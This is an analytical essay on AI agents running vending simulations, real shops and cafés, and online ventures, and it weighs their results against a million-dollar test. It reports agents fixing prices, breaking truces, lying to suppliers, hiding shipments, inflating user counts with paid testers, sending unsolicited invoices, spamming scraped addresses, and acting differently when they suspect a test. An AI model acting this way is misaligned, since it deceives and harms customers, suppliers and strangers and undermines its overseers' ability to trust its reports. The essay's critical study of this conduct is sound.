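Epoch AI goes too far in concluding that even the top models capture "only a small fraction of skilled-human performance", because the $63,000 is an estimate and not the score of a person who played the game. Andon also wrote the simulation, so it presumably knows things about the customers that a player would have to discover by trial and error. The only human result is the $844 from the first version, which had different rules, and that player's game lasted just 67 simulated days.

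If the estimate is right, Gemini 4 Carbon's score is 26% of a good human player's. If skilled players actually made $30,000, its score would be 55% of theirs. Andon's straight-line fit shows the record rising by $822 a month. At that rate, models would take almost five years to get from Astra's score to $63,000, but the fit is based on less than a year of records, too little to reliably predict the next five years.

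### The competition of July 2026

All these scores come from agents with no competitors. Andon also runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents have machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but each has its own score.

On 24 July 2026, Andon matched Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agents knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. They could report each other to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody acted on it.

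TechFeed gives the closing balances as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Several news reports got these balances wrong. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents $11,182 as Opus 5's balance in the competition, but that is its average from playing alone. Against rivals, Opus 5 finished with 37% less than that, and Sol finished with 23% less than its solo score of $9,619. An agent on Amazon would face rivals from the first day, so the solo scores probably overstate how well the models would do there.

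Sol also proposed one of the price-fixing schemes. All three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol suggested that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

A hypothetical example shows why an agent might be tempted to undercut the others. If 300 customers split evenly between three machines charging $2.15, each agent makes a $65 profit. Arena customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, so an agent that charges a cent less could sell to all 300 and make $192, until the others respond.

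Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. It once identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and also suggested dividing the products among the agents. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 told suppliers about competing offers that didn't exist.

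Claude models had done this before. In February, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and sent its rivals to expensive suppliers. In September, however, Andon ran four games between Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, and none of the models joined a cartel. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

### What "legally" would have to rule out

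Suleyman's January 2026 post requires the agent to make its million "legally", which could be an instruction to the agent or a condition that somebody checks afterwards. The instruction alone wouldn't be enough, since Opus 5 fixed prices even after identifying the practice as possibly illegal.

A check would catch only some of the behaviour in the Arena. Competitors break US law when they agree on a minimum price, even if they don't keep to it. If the trade had been real, Sol's offence would have been making the deal at $2.15, and undercutting it at $2.14 would have been ordinary competition. The 11 broken truces are therefore a reason not to trust Opus 5, but they aren't evidence that it broke the law.

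Lies to suppliers are harder to classify, because human buyers bluff too, and whether such a bluff is unlawful depends on the country and the circumstances. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. In another run it claimed to be paying $1.00 for a soda that cost it $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. The suppliers would have had no way of finding out, so a legality check based on complaints and lawsuits would miss nearly all of these lies. Andon could tell only because it had the agent's reasoning and records. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in view or clearly made the number up.

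Other profits would be debts in a real business. GPT-6 Sol kept goods suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. In its notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Across the six games in July, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655. An auditor would have to subtract what the agent owed before deciding whether it had passed the test.

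However, requiring honesty might not make the test much harder. Sol's refunds came to about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its closing balance, and it still won. GPT-6 Astra has the second-highest solo score on record, and Andon says it never lied. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier and started cartels, yet Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it finished behind both its rivals. Opus 4.8 was more honest than earlier Claude models and did badly, but mainly because it overpaid, fell for scams and left its machine empty. Each model has had only a few runs, but so far competence seems to matter much more than cheating.

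### Agents that suspect a simulation

An agent may treat customers differently if it concludes they are imaginary. When a rival proposed fixing prices, Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation had no rule against it, accepted, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Another time it refused because collusion was "probably against the rules". Andon thinks the model was usually trying to avoid a penalty rather than acting on ethical grounds.

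Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was wrong "even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. In other business simulations at Andon, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

These models might not behave better with real customers. A model that justifies price-fixing on the grounds that the customers are fake isn't necessarily fixing prices for that reason, and it might produce another excuse when the customers are real.

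Suspicion can also make an agent too careful. Claude Fable 5.2 realised that it was in a test and remembered the Vending-Bench paper, including the elasticities, reference prices and base sales in the customer formula. According to 新智元, it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions, and it was partly right, since Andon had built both into the test. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It came twelfth, with $9,628. Andon attributes only part of this result to caution, because the model also haggled weakly and forgot things.

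The best evidence on how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour comes from outside business. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that told the model the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. Andon could run the same comparison by adding such a line to half of its Vending-Bench runs.

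Anthropic's audits suggest that models' awareness of being tested is a growing problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

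Using real money wouldn't necessarily solve this. Being given $100,000 and asked to turn it into a million in six months looks very much like a benchmark, and the agent may treat it as one. Bank statements and letters from customers might not convince it that the business is real, because a good simulation would contain those too. An agent that wrongly believed it was in a simulation might lie to real suppliers and refuse refunds to real customers.

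## Shops and cafés run by AI agents

Andon Labs has also put AI agents in charge of businesses with real customers. It began in 2025 with a snack shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and in April 2026 it opened a boutique elsewhere in the city and a café in Stockholm. The boutique's agent started with $100,000, the same sum as in Suleyman's test, but Andon asked it only to make a profit. The boutique and the café have both lost money, and the boutique's losses are probably much larger than the figures usually given.

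### Project Vend

Anthropic called the office shop Project Vend. The agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It took requests from employees over Slack, looked for suppliers and set prices. Andon's staff stocked the fridge and shelves, and a person had to approve every purchase.

The shop lost money in its first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, Claudius quoted low prices without checking what the goods would cost, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes (small, very heavy blocks of metal) at a substantial loss. It also claimed for a while to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

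For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It also rewrote the instructions and improved the harness, so Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep records on customers, set itself reminders, and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic didn't train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against people trying to trick Claudius.

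Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery dates moved back, but both became more realistic. A checklist like this is easy to add and doesn't require a better model. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures in the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement.

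Anthropic added two more agents. One of them, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and stress balls, many of which sold at a decent profit. It even made money on some of the tungsten cubes, partly because Andon had bought a laser etching machine to engrave them in-house.

The other new agent, Seymour Cash, was supposed to be a strict chief executive. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of an item. It refused more than a hundred requests to go easy on a customer and approved about eight times as many. It was also unreliable with figures. In one message, it subtracted revenue of $2,649.20 from a target of $15,000 and got $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence"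 until morning.

Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of Cash. It points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and so had many of the same blind spots. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace human oversight with a second AI. Clothius probably helped more because it had a separate job, which left Claudius free to focus on food and drinks.

By the end of the second phase, the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had become rare. This was a clear improvement, but the sums were small. The shop took $408.75 on a day that Cash celebrated as more than double the target. Anthropic's report doesn't mention computing costs or the wages of the people who filled the shelves, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that Claudius couldn't yet reliably make a profit on even the most popular items.

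### What customers could talk the agents into

Claudius remained easy to fool. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee claimed, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted the claim and, after more persuasion, announced that a staff member named Mihir was now the actual chief executive. Anthropic had to give the post back to Cash.

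Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash supported the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other if the market price moved. Nobody was trying to cheat anyone, but a colleague told the agents that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. An agent trading alone, as in Suleyman's test, would have had no colleague to tell it about the law.

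Anthropic's employees grew tired of these games, so the company lent Claudius to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tried the setups from both phases. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, they talked the agent into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, at a cost of hundreds of dollars.

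The reporters were trying to break the agent, so their success is weak evidence of how ordinary shoppers would treat it. Claudius also bargained with its customers in a chat, whereas Amazon shoppers mostly see a fixed price. The same weakness could still be expensive for an Amazon seller, because suppliers negotiate and buyers ask for refunds with stories that the seller can't easily check.

### A boutique with $100,000

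Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 on Union Street in Cow Hollow, a prosperous part of San Francisco. Andon had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It put $100,000 in an account, gave its agent, Luna, a payment card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By July Andon had moved it to Claude Fable 5.

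Luna did much of the work of starting a business. The bzh.life article *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, drawing on a Bloomberg article, reports that Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. Luna also applied for a loan. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) adds that Luna advertised jobs on Indeed and held about 20 video interviews with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had never worked in a shop. It hired two people, wrote a staff handbook, and arranged rubbish collection and a burglar alarm.

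Luna then chose to stock books, candles, board games, art prints, snacks, and clothing and mugs with its own smiley-face logo. Some of the goods came from local artists and traders, but an employee quoted in etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) said that many of the rest came from Amazon. Luna was therefore mostly reselling other people's products, whereas Suleyman imagined an AI selling its own on Amazon.

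Buying anything was hard. In the spring the goods had no price tags, so customers picked up a telephone and asked Luna what things cost. *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (Spider's Web, 2026), drawing on the New York Times, lists a mug at $28, a handful of pistachios at $14 and a bar of soap at $10. An SFGate reporter who visited in September tried to buy an Olipop soda, and Luna replied that it didn't sell lollipops. The clerk beside the reporter wasn't allowed to take the money.

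### Who ran the shop

The staff do all the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves, while Luna handles prices, orders and suppliers. The staff also unlock the shop and watch for thieves.

Andon signed the lease, helped with the permits and formally employs the staff. Andon employee Leah Stamm served as Luna's main human contact. A monitoring program checks Luna's actions against its instructions and alerts Andon when Luna breaks one, so that people can intervene over Slack. They had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the workers paid attention to it.

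Accounts of Luna's independence differ. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under the agent's name, lists orders for tinned fish, deals with artists and changes to the rota that it says no human approved first. It also says that Luna takes broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board", meaning people at Andon. The SFGate reporter wrote that humans still had to rubber-stamp any decision. The post is not independent evidence, but apart from the SFGate report, nothing suggests that anyone at Andon approved every small purchase, such as a box of candles. People there were involved in larger decisions.

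In August Andon announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, and most headlines credited or blamed the agent. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. After people noticed the problem, someone at Andon prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. This prompt all but suggested dismissal. Luna recommended "parting ways", and Andon's staff reviewed and approved the recommendation, then carried it out.

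The staff also manage Luna to some extent. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a dropped coaster and asked for somebody to pick it up. The clerk sometimes ignored Luna's orders to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Another employee, Kaia Rivera, said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. No log of interventions includes this help, and Andon would struggle to count it, since a clerk who quietly ignores a bad instruction may leave no record.

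### What the shop has really lost

In April the founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 of goods. Bloomberg reported a loss of about $13,000, which is the difference between those two figures and so excludes wages and rent. But on 22 April, *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) reported that the shop was making a profit, which could be true only of the margin on the goods it had sold.

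Later reports conflict on how much money Luna had left. About four months after the opening, Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing the New York Times, reported that Luna was "down $62,000", which would leave $38,000. But in September the SFGate reporter put the remaining money at $60,000, in a shop where monitors display the sales to the dollar. The German trade site etailment also reported just over $60,000 remaining, with revenue of about $20,000 and an Anthropic bill of about $20,000 for running the AI. The $62,000 may have been a balance misreported as a loss, or the New York Times may have counted costs that weren't paid from Luna's account.

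Luna's account can't have covered both the rent and the wages. If the balance fell by $40,000 while $20,000 came in, about $60,000 went out. Five months' rent is $37,500. The opening hours on Andon Market's website add up to 56 a week, so one clerk at a time, at the lowest reported wage of $22 an hour, would cost about $27,100 over 22 weeks. Together, rent and wages would come to about $64,600, before any spending on stock. Andon pays the staff, so the wages are almost certainly missing from the account. The rent was missing in April and may still be.

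Counting everything gives a much larger loss:

| April to mid-September 2026 | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $37,500 | Five months at $7,500 |
| Wages | $27,100 | One clerk at $22 an hour whenever the shop is open |
| Running the AI | $20,000 | Reported in September |
| Stock | $15,000 | Spending by late April only |
| Total costs | $99,600 | |
| Sales | $20,000 | Reported in September |
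| **Loss** | **$79,600** | |

This estimate is probably low because it leaves out the painters, payroll taxes, any hours when two clerks worked together, and all the stock that Luna bought after April. Unsold goods are worth something, but probably not much if few people want them. For the first four months, the same method gives about $67,000 if sales and AI costs built up evenly. That is close to $62,000, so the New York Times may have counted the rent and wages.

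Luna calculated that the shop would break even at about $500 in sales a day. But the rent, wages and AI costs in the table come to about $540 a day, before the cost of goods. Actual sales averaged about $130 a day. The AI cost about the same, or roughly $5 an hour around the clock, and Andon could have employed another full-time clerk for that money.

Shortly after the opening, Luna forecast a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and they were right. Even if the shop had no costs, it would need almost 19 years at its present rate of sales to take in the $900,000 that separates Luna's stake from Suleyman's target.

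### The café in Stockholm

Andon's café opened on 18 April 2026 in Vasastan, a district of central Stockholm. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had a budget of about $21,000. Two human baristas made the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with bakeries and wholesalers. Many of these steps normally require BankID, the app Swedes use to prove their identity. An AI can't have a BankID, so Mona had to find ways around the requirement.

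The first reports sounded very promising. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the café's first two weeks. The café took in about $4,800 in that time, according to Дукач's *Как ИИ управляет реальным бизнесом*. That is about $340 a day, more than double what Andon Market was taking.

Other reports from the same month were much gloomier because they covered spending. By early May the café had taken in about $5,700, but Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), using the Associated Press's figures, reported that less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Andon's staff hoped the cost of opening explained the spending.

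The Israeli news site ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that Andon's café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 while Gemini ran it, a loss of $29,000. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *ИИ-агенты пробуют себя в бизнесе* gives a loss of about $30,000 over two months, so the two reports probably cover the same period. The café's $21,000 budget and its sales add up to only $30,000, so Andon must have put in at least $8,000 more or left some bills unpaid.

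These figures, which presumably all come from Andon, also explain the reports of a boom. If the café took $4,800 in its first two weeks and $9,000 in two months, its daily sales fell by nearly three-quarters after that first fortnight, to about $90. Curiosity about an AI manager probably brought in many of the early customers, and most of them evidently didn't become regulars.

Much of the money went on things the café couldn't use. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the baristas explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept going off, it bought 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed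 these purchases to customers.

Andon later switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which gave more weight to costs and cut the orders. But during the summer, Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether because staff were throwing away unsold pastries. In November a visitor found the display case empty, and the only food on sale was a chocolate ball wrapped in plastic. A barista quoted in Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat, and left saying they wouldn't be back. Kenh14 gets the café's opening date wrong, but its account fits the latest sales figures.

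Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running Mona costs at least as much as the café takes in. Ten espressos at the original price of about $3.50 would bring in $35, which also wouldn't cover the baristas' wages for long.

### Forgetting, planning and judgement

Some of these are plainly failures of memory. Hanna Petersson of Andon blamed Mona's repeated orders on its limited context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. When an old order for gloves dropped out of the window, Mona ordered more without taking it into account. Luna's attendance policy dropped out of use in a similar way, since Luna had written it down but didn't look it up until somebody asked. Better records and reminders should fix much of this, as they seem to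 have done for Claudius.

The gaps in the rota were failures of planning. Luna failed to schedule anybody for the opening weekend and had to find someone at the last minute. Later mistakes closed the shop for several days. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. It could have prevented this by comparing two lists before answering, and a procedure like the one Anthropic gave Claudius might well have been enough.

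Better records wouldn't have stopped Luna from charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb with a list price of $25, or helped it judge how many scented candles people on one street would buy. Its worst decision was probably the choice of stock. The SFGate reporter compared the goods to joke Christmas presents and found nobody else in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon. In Vending-Bench, the agent also has to choose its stock, but only for a vending machine. Suleyman's agent has a much wider range of goods to choose from and has to begin by working out what people want.

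Mona also showed bad judgement about food, and a better memory might have made this worse. It had an accurate record of the pastries the baristas threw away, but no record of the customers who would leave because there were no pastries. A good manager would have ordered six pastries instead of twenty and watched what happened, or asked the baristas.

Agents that are eager to please are easy to manipulate. Mona cut the price of an espresso from about $3.50 to $1 because customers suggested it. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them run a business like a friend who wants to be nice. This may also be why Luna was lenient with its staff. It answered all 27 late arrivals that Andon recorded with some version of "no worries". When one worker asked for a small advance on her pay, it offered to send the money through the payment app Venmo, though it had no account.

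The press has given this leniency far more coverage than its small cost justifies. In July one worker opened the shop 91 minutes late. Sales averaged $130 over an eight-hour day, so the delay would have lost the shop about $25. Lukas Petersson has said that more ruthless models made more money in Andon's tests, but a stricter Luna would still have had a shop full of things few people wanted to buy.

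More serious accusations rest on weaker evidence. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna lied about the shop, spied on its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan by mistake. An AI wrote the entry's summary, so it needs checking against other accounts. SUCCESS (2026) supports part of it, reporting that Luna saw on security footage that an employee was looking at a phone, and rewrote the handbook. It also reports that Luna paid its female employees $2 an hour less than a male one. With only two or three workers, nobody can tell whether the reason for the difference was their sex, their experience or the job.

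### What one shop can show

Andon has opened one boutique and one café. A different street, a better first order or a popular local artist might have changed the result of either. The two agents also began with different models, in different countries and trades, so comparing them gives almost no evidence about whether Claude or Gemini is the better manager. Both businesses changed models partway through, and the new model took over the old one's stock and reputation. The boutique's failure to recover under Fable 5 therefore isn't strong evidence against that model.

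Andon also hasn't run a human comparison, such as giving an experienced shopkeeper $100,000 and similar premises. Many new shops lose money in their first five months. Luna is probably largely responsible for Andon Market's low sales, but not for the $7,500 monthly rent. A person with the same lease would also have to earn $250 a day just to cover it.

Some individual decisions are easier to compare. Andon replayed the dismissal with seven leading models at very little cost, without having to run a shop for each. In September it opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform that runs its own businesses, so that other people could have an agent run their companies. If enough of them publish their accounts, including the failures, there may finally be more than one run to examine. But the first volunteers will probably be enthusiasts, and those who lose money may not report it.

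Publicity also makes the sales figures hard to interpret. Andon Market's website advertises the shop's appearance on the front page of the New York Times, and few new boutiques get such coverage. Some visitors come to see the AI, not to shop. When the clerk spoke to IEEE Spectrum about an hour into his shift, two people had already taken free pins and stickers and left without buying anything. An ordinary shop with the same goods might have sold even less, or it might have had fewer visitors and a better reputation.

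The founders, Petersson and Backlund, said in April that they didn't expect the shop to make money. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that they are using it to see what Luna can and can't handle, and plan to use the results to improve AI benchmarks. Failures are therefore useful to them, and so is the attention. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose for the shop except marketing for Andon. That is too harsh, since the logs have shown real weaknesses that the simulations missed. But an owner who needed a profit would have stepped in over the candles long before September, and would probably never have rented the shop.

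Andon's trial is also a poor imitation of Suleyman's test because it used a physical shop. An online seller doesn't have to rent a shop or schedule staff to run it, and it can replace a failed product within days. It can also reach far more customers than a shop on Union Street can, which it would need to do to make $900,000 in a few months. Luna might have done better online, although it would still have had to choose something people wanted to buy.

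The agents also did not start with the strongest models. Luna ran on Sonnet 4.6 when it opened the shop, although the larger Opus 4.6 already held the Vending-Bench record. Andon plans to keep upgrading Luna's model during the three-year lease. A later model may well avoid mistakes such as forgetting policies and ordering gloves. Andon could better test whether it can also choose what to sell by giving it an empty shop and a new $100,000 than by giving it Luna's remaining stock.

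## Online ventures and trading accounts

People were letting AI models plan online businesses before Suleyman published his test. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" and that he was its link to the physical world. Fortune (2023) reports that he gave it $100 and the single goal of turning it into as much money as possible.

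GPT-4 suggested a website that would earn commissions on sustainable products. It designed the site, wrote prompts for a logo, and allocated $77.16 of the budget to a domain name, hosting and advertising. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* reports that Fall claimed to have raised about $7,800 from investors after four days and earned $130 in revenue after a week. Four weeks after he began, he said his other work would take priority over the project. The site still had only one blog post and some placeholder text.

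Fall carried out GPT-4's plans and reported the figures himself. He also supplied the audience through his Twitter account, whose following grew from under 4,000 to over 96,000 within weeks. The Hustle doubts that anyone would have invested without the publicity. The $7,800 also shows a gap in Suleyman's test. If investors' money counts towards the closing balance, HustleGPT multiplied its stake almost 80 times in four days with hardly any sales. A ban on borrowing wouldn't close this gap, because investors buy a share of a business rather than lend to it.

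### A day in charge of an app

By 2026 agents could carry out their own plans. That summer Bottleneck Labs, which runs trials of AI agents, put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of a live business for 24 hours. The business was GutCheck, an iPhone app in which people with irritable bowel syndrome keep a toilet diary. It had 61 users. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* calls the agent Saul and says it was told to "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

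According to *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026), the full prompt was harsher. It told Saul that this was the company's last review, that the company would close permanently if revenue and user numbers didn't grow significantly, and that any unspent money would count for nothing.

Saul had $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. It also had an email address, full control of a Mac mini, permission to change the app's code, and unlimited use of the model. A loop repeatedly sent it the message "continue" to keep it running. Bottleneck had arranged the App Store permissions beforehand so that Apple's manual checks wouldn't delay Saul.

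Saul started well. It checked the company's cash, users and subscriptions, made several useful changes to the code, and reasoned that it should spend most of its time finding users. But it couldn't get past bot checks on sites such as Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from advertising through Apple and Meta.

It turned to email and sent many messages to people who had signed up to test the app. It also asked Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a support group for patients, whether it could promote GutCheck on the group's forum. He agreed, but a bot check blocked the post, so Saul asked Roberts to post it himself, and he agreed.

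With time running out, Saul paid the testing service TestFi $99.50 for 50 testers to raise the user count, and set up the campaign to give them an incentive to buy the app. In the last 12 hours it also changed the price six times, first to a discounted $4.99 a year and finally to free. It lost three hours when Chrome used up the computer's memory, which Saul never noticed.

Some of the trouble was Bottleneck's fault. Saul couldn't get the security code for a card it had created because the bank's card service was broken, and Bottleneck hadn't tested it properly. Saul's other card failed when its login expired and Saul logged back in with the wrong email address. Saul finally asked TestFi for instructions on paying by bank transfer, which was resourceful, though it was trying to buy fake growth.

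### Where the $447 went

Saul finished with 66 users, no new revenue and a balance of $250.50. The balance had fallen by $99.50, exactly the price of the TestFi campaign. Yet Bottleneck's headline gives the loss as $447.

The other $347.50 was probably the cost of running the model. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a report on a later trial, adds the model bills to the money the agents spent and calls the total a loss. Saul used 320.7 million tokens of input, so $347.50 would come to about $1.08 per million tokens. That price is plausible because an agent resends most of its history to the model at every step, and AI companies usually charge much less for text the model has already processed.

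On this reading, running Saul cost three and a half times as much as everything it bought. Gaining each of the five new users cost about $89, and some of them may have been paid testers.

### Seven more agents

Saul's conduct was partly due to its prompt. Saul was told that unspent money was worthless and that only users and revenue counted, so buying users was an obvious move. But the agents in the later trial behaved worse under a plainer instruction: "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

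Bottleneck gave seven models 72 hours, $300 each, browsing tools designed to get past bot checks, and accounts with the payment company Stripe. The agents spent about $360 of their budgets and $2,800 on computing. Their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 had paid itself.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 built a service that audits computer code. When its email provider limited its messages, it used Stripe, which emails invoices to customers automatically, to send strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. It considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action". Grok collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from the forum Hacker News and emailed them offers to rewrite their CVs. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. Bottleneck stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

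If Suleyman's $1 million meant revenue, an agent could buy most of it, as Grok bought its $5. Suppose an agent with $100,000 secretly pays people to buy from its shop, and payment fees take 3% each time. After 12 rounds, the shop will have recorded more than $1 million in sales, but the agent will have only about $69,000 left, so the trick wouldn't work if the test measured the closing balance.

### Why the products found no customers

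Other ventures have ended the same way. In a contest among seven coding agents with $100 each, all seven had a product online within two weeks but none had a customer, according to *AI Startup Race Week 2 Results*. *Case File #0781* describes 14 agents that ran an anonymous company through 781 work cycles and released more than 13 products without gaining any users. These accounts come from the people running the projects, but they have little reason to falsely report that they attracted no customers or users.

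Bot checks clearly hurt Saul and are the simplest explanation, but they can't be a complete one. The seven agents in Bottleneck's later trial had tools to get past the checks, and a person handled the promotion in the startup race.

Hardly anybody saw some of these products. The websites in Bottleneck's second trial had 11 genuine visitors between them. If 2% of visitors to a decent online shop buy something, a shop with 11 visitors has an 80% chance of selling nothing, so the lack of sales is almost no evidence of whether those products were any good.

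The emails are stronger evidence, because the agents sent 2,797 of them without making a sale. If each had been a separate chance to sell something, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.1%. But many went to the same people, and strangers who get three unwanted messages a day may refuse even a good offer.

The agents also did not run out of money. Bottleneck's seven agents finished with $1,740 of their $2,100 unspent, and their paid advertisements appeared only 76 times. The agents in the startup race spent just $70 of their $700 in the first week, according to *AI Startup Race Week 1 Results*. One of them wrote 412 blog posts, and another said it was ready to launch and then waited for permission.

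A good seller would have spent some of that money testing whether advertising was profitable. Suppose a click costs $1, 2% of visitors buy, and each sale brings in $39. Each visitor then brings in an average of $0.78, so the business loses money on advertising, and Suleyman's $100,000 would bring back only $78,000. If 3% buy, each visitor brings in $1.17, and more advertising means more profit. Each of Bottleneck's agents could have afforded the few hundred clicks needed to get a rough idea of which case applied.

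Agents may prefer building because it gives them quick feedback. They can see right away whether a program runs, but after emailing a stranger they may wait days and learn nothing. Almost every agent in Bottleneck's second trial chose to sleep most of the time, and one, Muse, slept more than 40 hours straight. Sleeping costs less than calling the model repeatedly while waiting for replies, but the agents could have used the time to find out what people wanted.

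The choice of products probably didn't help either. The agents offered code audits, CV rewrites and web page repairs, which potential customers could ask an AI model to do directly. Anyone else with an agent could also offer a product that takes an agent only an afternoon to build.

A project called Running Unattended had the same problem. Its agent, Tally, started with $100 and had 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue, with rules against spam and fake reviews. A person set up the accounts, and Tally decided what to sell. According to Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, Tally chose a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. It would have to sell 257 copies, which would take about 214 visitors a day if 2% of them bought one. On its second day it had 24 visitors and no sales. It also found another AI that sold similar guides and still had no revenue after about 200 days.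 Two days are far too few to judge Tally, but the other AI's record was a good reason to reconsider the product.

A well-known leader doesn't guarantee sales. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, May 2026) covers HurumoAI, a company founded by the journalist Evan Ratliff. Claw Times reports that it had no revenue and that Ratliff had to check everything the agents produced for invented claims. When he joked about a company outing, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used $30 of computing.

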